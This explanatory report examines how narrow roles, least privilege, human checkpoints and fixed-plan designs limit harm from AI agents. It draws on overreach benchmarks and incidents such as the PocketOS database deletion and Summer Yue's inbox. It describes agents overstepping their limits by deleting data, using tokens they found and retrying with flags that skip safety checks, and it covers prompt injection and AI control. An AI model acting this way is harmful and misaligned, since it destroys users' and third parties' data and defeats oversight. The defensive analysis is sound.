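# Redesigning workflows so that AI deployment safety depends less on model alignment

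## What does it mean for safety to depend less on alignment?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it do more than answer questions, such as run code, change records, send messages or make payments. An organisation that gives work to an agent can try to prevent harm by relying on the model to behave well. Alignment research aims to make models behave well by getting them to pursue what the people they work for intend. The organisation can also arrange the work so that bad behaviour does little damage. It can give the agent a narrow job and little access, make sure staff can undo most of what it does, and have a person approve the most important steps. The better these safeguards are, the less the organisation has to know about what goes on inside the model.

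### How an agent works, and how it oversteps

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent as a model that runs in a loop, planning, acting, looking at the result and adjusting until it finishes or needs a person. For example, an employee might ask an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. The main difference from ordinary software is that nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance.

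An agent needs a model, tools, such as access to email or the expense system, and an environment, which is the place where it runs and the files and systems it can reach. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and that environment. A rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars would be part of the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) draws a similar boundary, describing the harness as the scaffold around the model and the environment as the world in which the task takes place. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for corporate security managers, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from anything, though the word may suggest otherwise. Isolation depends on the environment and the controls around it.

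An agent also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove it is allowed to access another system. Credentials determine whether the agent has access, but not which of the many things it could do with that access are part of its job.

An agent overreaches when it acts beyond the authority the user gave it, whether or not harm follows. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a user named Emily who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. The deleted messages turn out to be promotions, so Emily has lost nothing of value, but the agent has still overreached. The researchers built their test environment on the principle that being able to delete a file is not permission to delete it. They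 left the unauthorised route open to see whether agents would take it, and agents did so in 19.2% of runs. *DelegationBench* (2026), which also uses the word overreach, points to research on the opposite error, in which an agent holds back work that the user did authorise.

Why would an agent overstep? Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), an engineering account of the company's coding agent, gives four reasons:

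- Overeagerness. The agent is working towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistakes. The agent takes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's work for its own.
- Prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that redirects an agent away from its task. An email in an inbox might contain a line telling the agent to forward the last ten messages to an outside address.
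- Misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue something other than what the people it works for intend.

The boundary between the first and the last is blurry. An agent that habitually goes further than its user wants is mildly misaligned under that broad definition, while Anthropic reserves the word for a model with a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see such models in practice. In July 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed incidents outside its tests, a week after OpenAI disclosed similar ones. The incidents make Anthropic's earlier remark a poor basis for planning, although they do not by themselves establish that the models had goals of their own.

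### One set of limits for several causes

In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Overeagerness is the likely cause here, but an instruction planted in a file or a model attempting sabotage could have produced the same command. A rule that stops the agent from deleting shared branches blocks the command whatever the cause. Anthropic writes, "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action." *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a way to derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. The design aims to stop and ask the user before every operation that departs from the task, "regardless of why the deviation occurs".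 OpenAI likewise wants permissions that still hold when agents are "mistaken or misaligned".

This matters because an organisation deciding whether to allow a request, such as one to delete something, usually has neither the time nor the means to establish what caused it. Even a guarantee of the model's good intentions would not be enough because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

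However, a limit that applies to all four causes may not be equally strong against each. An agent that has confused two databases does not look for a way around a limit, but a hijacked or misaligned agent might, and some overeager agents already do. In another case from the log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In a third, a safety check stopped a deployment and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped the check. A limit that is strong enough to stop mistakes may therefore be too weak to stop an opponent, and it is far less certain how well limits hold against a very capable one.

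### Motivation control and option control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the two approaches motivation control and option control. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the second essay in his series on solving the alignment problem, he defines motivation control as shaping an AI agent's motivations in desirable ways, and option control as shaping its options in desirable ways.

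His example is an employee who is deciding whether to hack her company's payment system and steal from it. Her decision depends on what she would gain, what she would have to do along the way, how likely she is to succeed, what happens if she fails and how good her honest alternative is. It also depends on how much she wants the money, dislikes the idea of stealing and fears being caught. An employer can both hire honest people and make the payment system hard to break into. Societies likewise make crime difficult and unlikely to succeed, and teach children that it is wrong.

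Carlsmith thinks that writing on alignment has focused too much on two extremes. One is a model that people could trust with any option and any amount of power. The other is a set-up that stays safe however bad the model's motivations are, which is what the research field called AI control works towards. Most of the "alignment" that people get from one another lies between these extremes, and so does most of what an organisation can do with its workflows. An organisation may restrict an agent tightly enough that a moderately reliable model is safe in the job, without claiming that a hostile one would be.

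Carlsmith's later essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* traces an agent's options to its capabilities and its environment, and distinguishes oversight from the rest of the environment. Workflow design acts almost entirely on the environment. It includes both permissions, which work like the bars of a prison, and oversight, such as a reviewer who reads a draft before it goes out, which works like a guard. Carlsmith's concept of option control is broader because it also includes making cooperation more attractive to the AI, which few companies have reason to try with an agent that handles invoices.

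He recommends doing as much of both kinds of control as possible, so that each can compensate if the other fails. He is most hopeful about option control for comparatively early and weak systems, and thinks heavy reliance on it should be temporary. He is worried about a superintelligent agent seizing power, which is a far larger risk than an agent deleting Emily's promotions. The distinction still applies at the smaller scale because a limit can work without persuading the agent. An overeager agent that never weighs the case for misbehaving still cannot send an email if it has no way to send one.

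### Reachable surface, blast radius and completed effect

How tightly does a given set-up restrict an agent? OpenAI offers three measures, and introduces them after a story about invoices.

A company uses an agent to process approved invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. Every component of the system may allow the payment, because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit. But a renewal is a contract, and the company never authorised the agent to enter into contracts. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to a manager. Conventional software would stop, because the renewal falls outside its rules.

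The reachable surface covers which data and systems are open to the agent, what it can do with them and where it can send things. For the invoice agent, that might be the invoices, vendor records, related correspondence and payment system.

The blast radius is the harm an agent could still do with every enforced limit in place. A payment system that rejects any amount above a threshold enforces a limit, so it reduces the blast radius. An instruction not to renew subscriptions does not reduce it, because the agent may misread or ignore the instruction.

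An agent's completed effect is the most consequential result it can bring about before someone or something else must decide. If the invoice agent can pay any approved vendor on its own, its completed effect includes a binding renewal. Requiring a manager to approve every new commitment limits the completed effect to a routine payment.

A workflow can depend less on alignment by one measure but not by another. Suppose an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The approval step limits what the agent can send as a reply, but it doesn't protect the sensitive records the agent has already read, which might leak by some other permitted route. An organisation that looked only at the approval step would overestimate how safe the workflow is.

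A coding example in the same guide shows the measures working together. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and a file in the project contains planted instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. Rules on the project block both changes. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but it cannot merge its proposals into the main code.

### A simple formula for damage

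A rough formula helps to show where each kind of protection acts. It is a simplification made for the purpose, and does not come from the literature:

expected damage = number of actions × share harmful × share not blocked by permissions × share not caught at a checkpoint × loss per action × share of the loss that cannot be recovered

| Factor | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Number of actions | A narrow role, meaning one bounded kind of work, and caps on how much the agent may do |
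| Share harmful | Alignment |
| Share not blocked by permissions | Least privilege: only the access the current task needs, for only as long as it needs it |
| Share not caught at a checkpoint | A person, or a separate model or rule, that reviews actions before they take effect |
| Loss per action | Limits on amounts, and on how much one action can touch |
| Share of the loss that cannot be recovered | Backups, undo functions and staging, which means holding an action as a draft until someone releases it |

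Alignment acts on the second factor and workflow design on the other five. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 10,000 actions in a month, and 1% of them (100) are harmful. Permissions stop 80 of those, and a reviewer catches half of the remaining 20. The ten that get through cause losses of $500 each, or $5,000 in total, and the company recovers 60% of that, leaving expected damage of $2,000. Either a better-aligned model that attempted half as many harmful actions or permissions that stopped 90 of the 100 would reduce the expected damage to $1,000.

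The two improvements have the same effect in the formula, but one is easier to confirm. An administrator can test whether a payment system rejects a forbidden transfer. The share of harmful actions is harder to confirm because it depends on how the model behaves in situations nobody has tried yet, and it can change with the next version.

If alignment fails completely and every action is harmful, the same numbers give $200,000. This figure, which is similar to the blast radius, is the one to use when judging how far an organisation depends on its model. It is optimistic because it assumes that the permissions and the reviewer work as well against a hostile agent as against one that makes mistakes.

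The main weakness of the formula is that its factors are not independent. Multiplying them is sound only if each share refers to the actions that got past the previous step. Someone who measures each safeguard separately and multiplies the results will often underestimate the risk, because a misaligned or hijacked agent may favour the harmful actions that the permissions allow and the reviewer is likely to miss.

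Safeguards can also weaken one another. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of its permission requests, and that people who see many such requests stop paying close attention. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the 93% alone does not prove carelessness. Still, a company that sends more actions to a reviewer should expect less care over each one. Tight permissions can also reduce safety. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push users towards tools with less oversight. Every factor may be worse with those tools. Success also affects the first and fifth factors, because a company that has had a good year with its agent will be inclined to give it more work with more at stake.

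An average can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. For an agent that loses $2,000 in a typical month but could wipe out the customer database, we need to measure the completed effect as well as the expected damage.

### Older roots

Long before AI agents existed, organisations used computer security and accounting to protect themselves from people and programs they could not fully trust. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for protecting stored information from unauthorised use or modification. One was least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Fewer privileges mean less damage from accidents and errors as well as attacks, so the principle applies whether or not the user is malicious.

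The same paper contains an early version of the human checkpoint, a point where work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects it. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access to an object. The rule is meant to discourage abuse by giving people an opportunity to judge whether the access is necessary.

Accountants developed a related idea, separation of duties, in response to fraud. It means splitting a consequential task so that no single person can complete it alone. If one clerk can add a supplier to the books and another has to approve payments, paying a false supplier requires two dishonest people, and an honest mistake goes through only if both clerks miss it. AGA's *Internal Controls* (2026), training material from an association of government accountants in the United States, recommends the practice against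 both fraud and mismanagement. The federal standard, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), now tells managers to prioritize controls that prevent a problem over those that detect it later.

Agents do not fit these older controls exactly. Access rules in conventional software define precisely what a role may do. An agent receives much of its authority in ordinary language, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and an instruction such as "tidy up my inbox" leaves the limits unclear. An agent's job can also change from one hour to the next, while an employee may keep the same access for years. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the report on agents that accompanies the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, therefore extend least privilege from a fixed minimum to one that changes with the task. An agent that needs more access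 partway through must obtain explicit authorisation rather than rely on broad permissions granted at installation.

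## How often do agents overstep, and what damage follows?

In tests designed to tempt them, agents overstep in about one run in five. Nobody knows the rate in everyday work, because public records list failures but not successful tasks. The damage ranges from almost nothing, as with Emily's deleted promotions, to the loss of a company's live database. The severity depends mostly on what the agent could access and whether anyone could undo its actions.

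### AuthorizationBench: behaviour without enforced limits

Emily's story comes from the paper that introduces AuthorizationBench, Zhang and colleagues' set of tasks for measuring overreach. They began with 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their users' instructions, which they found in news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents and research papers. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then reports the correct fix. The researchers judge completion and authorisation separately, so this run counts as both a success and an overreach.

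The 286 tasks are variations on the 44 cases, with different settings, stakes and kinds of pressure on the agent. They cover ten areas, including finance, healthcare, travel and software. The pressure can come from the instruction, such as a request with no clear stopping point, or from the surroundings, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In 118 tasks, the pressure is a malicious prompt injection containing either an order to take the forbidden action or forged permission for it.

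Each task runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated services and invented records, where the agent can take both permitted and forbidden routes. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses requests outside the authorisation, but never warns the agent unprompted. The test therefore measures what agents do when permissions are not enforced. A company that enforced permissions on the same agents would see them succeed in overstepping less often, even if they tried just as often.

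The researchers tested four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 1,315 runs (19.2%). Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

The agents completed 92.2% of the tasks, and configurations that completed more did not overstep any less. On average, overreach was about as common at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort (19.3%). But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

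Across 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure, agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%). This may be because developers train models to resist injected instructions, though the study did not test this. Whatever the reason, a company that prepares only for attackers leaves a large part of the problem unaddressed.

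Agents overstepped only slightly less often, if at all, when the forbidden action would directly cause harm, such as exposing private data or losing money. In 91 matched pairs, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the action would cause such harm and in 20.8% where it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across the whole benchmark, 834 runs (about 12%) included a directly harmful overreach.

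Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This association does not show that asking prevents overreach, because whatever makes an agent cautious on a particular task may lead it both to ask and to stay within bounds. The simulated user was also always available and always gave the right answer, which most managers cannot guarantee. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent asked the user anything, it asked its first question only after its first forbidden action.

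The team also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of these sets of three, the agent overstepped at least once. If every run carried an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, the figure would be about 47% (1 − 0.808³). The gap suggests that a given agent tends to overstep repeatedly on some tasks and hardly ever on others. If so, a few trial runs could reveal much of the risk of using an agent for a job, provided the trials resemble the job.

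The 19.2% overstepping rate that Zhang and colleagues report is useful for comparing agents on difficult tasks, but it is a poor forecast of how often an agent will overstep in an office. It does not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what the user authorised. They built every task around a known way of overstepping and put pressure on the agent in each one, while a normal working day includes plenty of tasks with neither. On the other hand, they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they will have missed others. Their runs also stopped after about five minutes or 35 turns, too soon to show problems that build up over days.

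### The effect of the harness

A second study gives a better idea of how much the set-up around the model matters. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 500 harmless requests and recorded about 7,500 runs. One request was to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old file holding the only copy of the live system's credentials. Three of the four agents shown in the paper's example deleted that file.

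The table gives the share of runs with at least one overreach for the three models that the researchers tried in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands stopped to ask before continuing, while the other three ran in permissive modes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Switching models within a single harness never changed the rate as much.

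A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the scoring rules had flagged were not overreach, so the reported rates are probably somewhat too high. Correcting for these false alarms would still leave a wide gap. The OpenHands figures also leave out runs that timed out. In some of those, the agent may have been waiting for an answer, and the effect of leaving them out is harder to assess.

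OpenHands was also one of the three harnesses in AuthorizationBench, where it had almost no advantage. Agents overstepped in 18.1% of runs with OpenHands, against 19.7% and 19.6% with the other two. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A likely reason for the contrast is that AuthorizationBench lets agents take the forbidden action in every harness. If so, the pause for an answer is what protected users in the coding study, and a company that switches it off should not expect the same good results from the product.

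Spelling out the limits in the instructions takes little effort and seems to reduce overreach, though how much it helps varies a great deal from one task to another. Qu and colleagues tested this with 76 pairs of requests that were identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. Removing that paragraph raised the overreach rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%, and for GLM-4.6 from zero to 17.1%. In the larger set of 500, where many other features of the task varied too, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

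*SNARE* (2026), another study of coding agents, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless requests. The researchers generated scenarios specifically to bring out this behaviour, and different scenarios would have given a different rate, so the close match with AuthorizationBench's figure means little. In one scenario, the task was only to move an old database to a new format, and all four agents in the paper's example leaked production credentials along the way.

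### What users report

Tests with invented users can miss problems that bother real users. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for complaints in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling delegated work in a way the user had not expected, and counted 6,623 separate failures in those posts.

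In their taxonomy, 7.5% of those 6,623 failures involved agents doing work outside the task, 4.2% involved agents taking consequential steps without asking, and 1.3% involved agents bypassing a security control. Two smaller categories, for agents that left their assigned role or gave too much power to other agents, bring overreach to 14.4% of reported failures. Some of the 13.0% that broke an explicit instruction would presumably count as well. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was about agents that kept running without making progress.

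The 14.4% is not a share of tasks, and it is doubtful evidence of which failures are common. The researchers showed 73 experienced users descriptions of five kinds of failure each and asked whether they had experienced them. The survey's ranking of failures had essentially no correlation with the ranking from Reddit. Five of the 17 people asked about agents bypassing security controls had experienced it, which would make it fairly widespread, although the sample is very small.

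The survey also found that people rated more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. Users can see flattery on the screen, for example, but may see no sign that an agent has read a file it shouldn't have. If these ratings are right, complaints and memories both under-represent the failures that matter most for safety.

### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account two days later as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He describes this sequence:

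1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found that some credentials did not match.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
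4. It used the token to send a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway carried out the deletion at once, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data, and the backups stored in the same volume went with it.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

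Crane says both the agent's built-in rules and the project's own rules included instructions to avoid destructive actions. When asked afterwards to explain its actions, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The command is a much better record of what went wrong than this explanation, because a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour.

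The founder and the provider disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could delete volumes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, including some tied to a single project and environment, and that this one had access to everything in the account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. So both accept that the token was far more powerful than the domain work required.

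The narrower token might not have saved the database. Abdelwahab's list includes no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, as seems likely, a token confined to that service's production environment could still have deleted the production volume. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have been safer.

Delaying deletions was the most dependable fix. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company held the deletion for 48 hours and let the customer undo it, but API requests took effect immediately. A delay on both routes would have limited the damage to an interruption, whichever token the agent had found, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since introduced one. A confirmation step might also have worked, but only if the agent could not complete it alone, as it could if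 the step only required typing "DELETE".

Railway told Crane on 27 April that it had recovered PocketOS's database, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than it first appeared, but the recovery came too late to help the rental companies on Saturday morning.

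### Summer Yue's inbox

Two months earlier, an agent had started deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta (Fortune, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an agent program running on a Mac mini at her home. Her request was nearly the same as Emily's. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

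Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks, and it had done well, so she connected it to her real one. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the larger volume of email triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of a long session with a shorter summary because a model can only take in so much text at once. The agent lost the instruction to wait and began deleting. Yue sent commands to stop from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to end the process.

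The agent was able to delete email, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the conversation, which was lost during compaction. The simplest remedy would have been to give the agent permission to read and label messages but not delete them. A confirmation step built into the harness would also have survived compaction, because it would not have depended on the model's memory. A stop button that worked from the phone would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

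Her trial run was sensible but did not test the one condition that mattered, the size of the inbox. Zhang and colleagues list this situation as one of their sources of pressure, in which a large but ordinary collection of material crowds out a detail that sets the task's limits.

It is unclear how many emails Summer Yue permanently lost, because accounts conflict. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the deletions irreversible. But the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

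Wang and colleagues recount that in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. The freeze was an instruction rather than an enforced limit, so it did not reduce the damage the agent could do.

### A wiped drive and an outage

Deleted data cannot always be recovered. In another case that Wang and colleagues describe, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity wanted to clear the cache, a store of temporary files, for one project. The agent needed access to only one folder but had access to the whole drive partition, and it deleted the partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. Restricting the agent to the project folder would have prevented the loss of the partition, and a separate backup would have let the user restore the files. The agent's error in the PocketOS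 case was much the same, but a provider elsewhere held another copy of PocketOS's data.

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services' Kiro agent was fixing a bug with elevated access inherited from the engineer it was working for. Changes to production normally needed approval from two people, but the inherited access let Kiro bypass that rule. It deleted and recreated the environment, taking down a service in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards. Giving Kiro its own identity, without the engineer's privileges, would have kept the second approval in place.

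The people who lost service in China had never used Kiro. Harm to people who don't use the agent is common enough to matter when an organisation estimates how much damage an agent could do. In a smaller case from the same collection, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place when asked. The agent's user lost nothing, so an organisation that counted only its own losses would record the incident as harmless.

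### The limits of incident data

Wang and colleagues assembled 695 incidents from two public collections and classified 261 of them as boundary violations, in which the AI went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. These counts don't give a rate of overstepping, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out over the same period. It would also be wrong to conclude that 38% of agent failures are overreach in the sense used here, because the researchers define an agent broadly. One of their examples is an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Only 91 of the 261 incidents involved a system that was leading the task by itself.

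The collections are also incomplete. Together, the two held 30 different incidents with "agent" in the title, but only six appeared in both. The researchers then checked a random tenth of the records that their own search had passed over and found that 8.2% qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 reported incidents. Other incidents are never reported, because a company that restores a deleted folder from backup has little reason to tell anyone, and a user who never notices an overreach cannot report it. The collections will therefore include too many dramatic failures relative to those that a safeguard contained.

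Early accounts of an incident tend to persist. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records "significant data loss". A report in the AI Incident Database says that PocketOS expects recovery to take weeks. A reader relying on either would overestimate the lasting damage and might conclude that no backup survived.

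Many of the most detailed accounts come from people with something at stake. Crane was an angry customer who had contacted lawyers, and in his post he blames Cursor and Railway at length but says little about why a powerful token was in a file that an agent could read. Abdelwahab works for Railway, whose API carried out the deletion, and in his post he recommends the company's own agent and tools. Their accounts are still strong evidence where they agree, for instance that the API deleted the volume immediately, because each had reasons to dispute the other's version.

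For anyone designing a workflow, the most serious gap in the reports is that they do not consistently record approval requirements or the range of actions the agent could take. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare incidents on both but could not. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether a narrower permission, a delay or a reviewer would have prevented a given loss. For PocketOS, they are public only because the founder and the provider each published an account within days, and the two accounts disagree about which tokens Railway offered.

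## How does dividing work into narrow roles limit harm?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine task when it ran into a problem and chose its own way around it. A narrow role takes away much of that choice, because the agent leaves everything outside its job to other agents, ordinary software or a person. Each agent then needs fewer tools and less information, so a mistake or hijacking can do less damage. However, the organisation loses some of the agent's ability to adapt and has to monitor what passes between roles.

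### Three ways to divide the work

An organisation can set the sequence of steps in advance and use a model only within single steps. For example, an expense system could use a model to read the amount on a hotel receipt. Ordinary code would then compare the amount with the nightly cap and either file the claim or send it to a manager. The model might misread the receipt, but it couldn't search for another credential or submit the claim by a different route.

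Leaving fewer decisions to the model also gives an attacker fewer chances to influence it. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections, groups its tasks by how much the user leaves for the agent to decide. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups are small, but the other sets of tasks show broadly the same pattern.

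Another option is to start a fresh copy of the agent for each task and delete it afterwards. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that this makes narrow access easier to impose on agents than on employees. An employee does many tasks in a week, and a manager who can't predict which files those tasks will need has to grant broad access or slow the work down. Each copy of an agent can have its own sandbox with only the files for its task, usually without any real customer data. Someone still has to work out what each task needs, but a wrong guess affects only that task.

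A fresh copy also starts without a long history. If a separate copy had sorted each of Summer Yue's emails, no copy would have had to hold so much text that it risked losing her instruction to wait.

Organisations can also separate proposing, reviewing and executing. Lee points out that they already do this for important decisions. Architects draw a factory before anyone builds it, and a lawyer shows a motion to colleagues and the client before filing it. An agent that only drafts proposals needs no power to carry them out. Lee thinks companies can accept the delay, because a week spent reviewing a blueprint matters little when construction takes months. This argument is convincing for factories but less so for answering customers or fixing software, where an agent could otherwise finish in minutes.

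### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs that apply the idea of narrow roles. Their principle is that untrusted text should not be able to trigger a consequential action after an agent reads it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building agents for particular applications.

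| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do | Work that becomes difficult or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | React to what an action returns | Requests the designers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Add a step because of something it reads | Investigations in which each finding determines the next step |
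| Map-reduce | A separate copy reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Let one document affect how it treats another | Detailed comparison of documents |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Read the material it is acting on | Planning that depends on what a document means |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Depart from the program | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance |
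| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Respond to the user's exact wording | Conversations in which the details of the request matter |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then writing one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another step, but it can still change the email's contents. Map-reduce gives tighter protection when an agent is searching for invoices. A separate copy of the model checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as one.

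In the dual-model pattern, the planning model refers to untrusted content through variables whose values it never sees. For example, it can request an email to "the address found in this document." A second model, which has no tools, reads the document and extracts the address, and ordinary software fills it in when sending the email. A prompt injection in the document could still cause the second model to extract the wrong address.

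Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how safety restrictions limit each of ten applications. A database assistant with a fixed plan can still run a query and chart the results, but it can't use those results to decide whether it needs more data. The safest version of their coding agent sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. The agent can't read explanations or examples, which are much of what makes documentation useful.

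The patterns are meant to stop prompt injection, but fixing the plan in advance also restrains an overeager agent. With a fixed plan, PocketOS's agent could not have added a search for access tokens halfway through its task. However, most of these designs rely on a model to write a sound plan. If that model misunderstands the request or is misaligned, the software will carry out a bad plan exactly as written. Having people write the sequence of steps avoids this problem. When a model writes the plan, a person can still read it before anything happens, which is easier than following an agent's actions one by one.

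### The measured cost of a fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a working version of the code-then-execute pattern. A planning model writes a Python program from the user's request alone, and a second model with no access to tools processes untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can enforce rules such as refusing to email private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

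Early tests on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat, suggested that CaMeL made agents only modestly less useful. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only six AgentDojo tasks that required the agent to change its plan along the way, so they built 60 tasks that all do. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how much less useful CaMeL made agents at answering questions about industrial equipment. *AgentSys* (2026) includes a rerun of AgentDojo with a small model. The table gives the share of tasks agents completed without an attack.

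| Source and tasks | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, industrial equipment | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |
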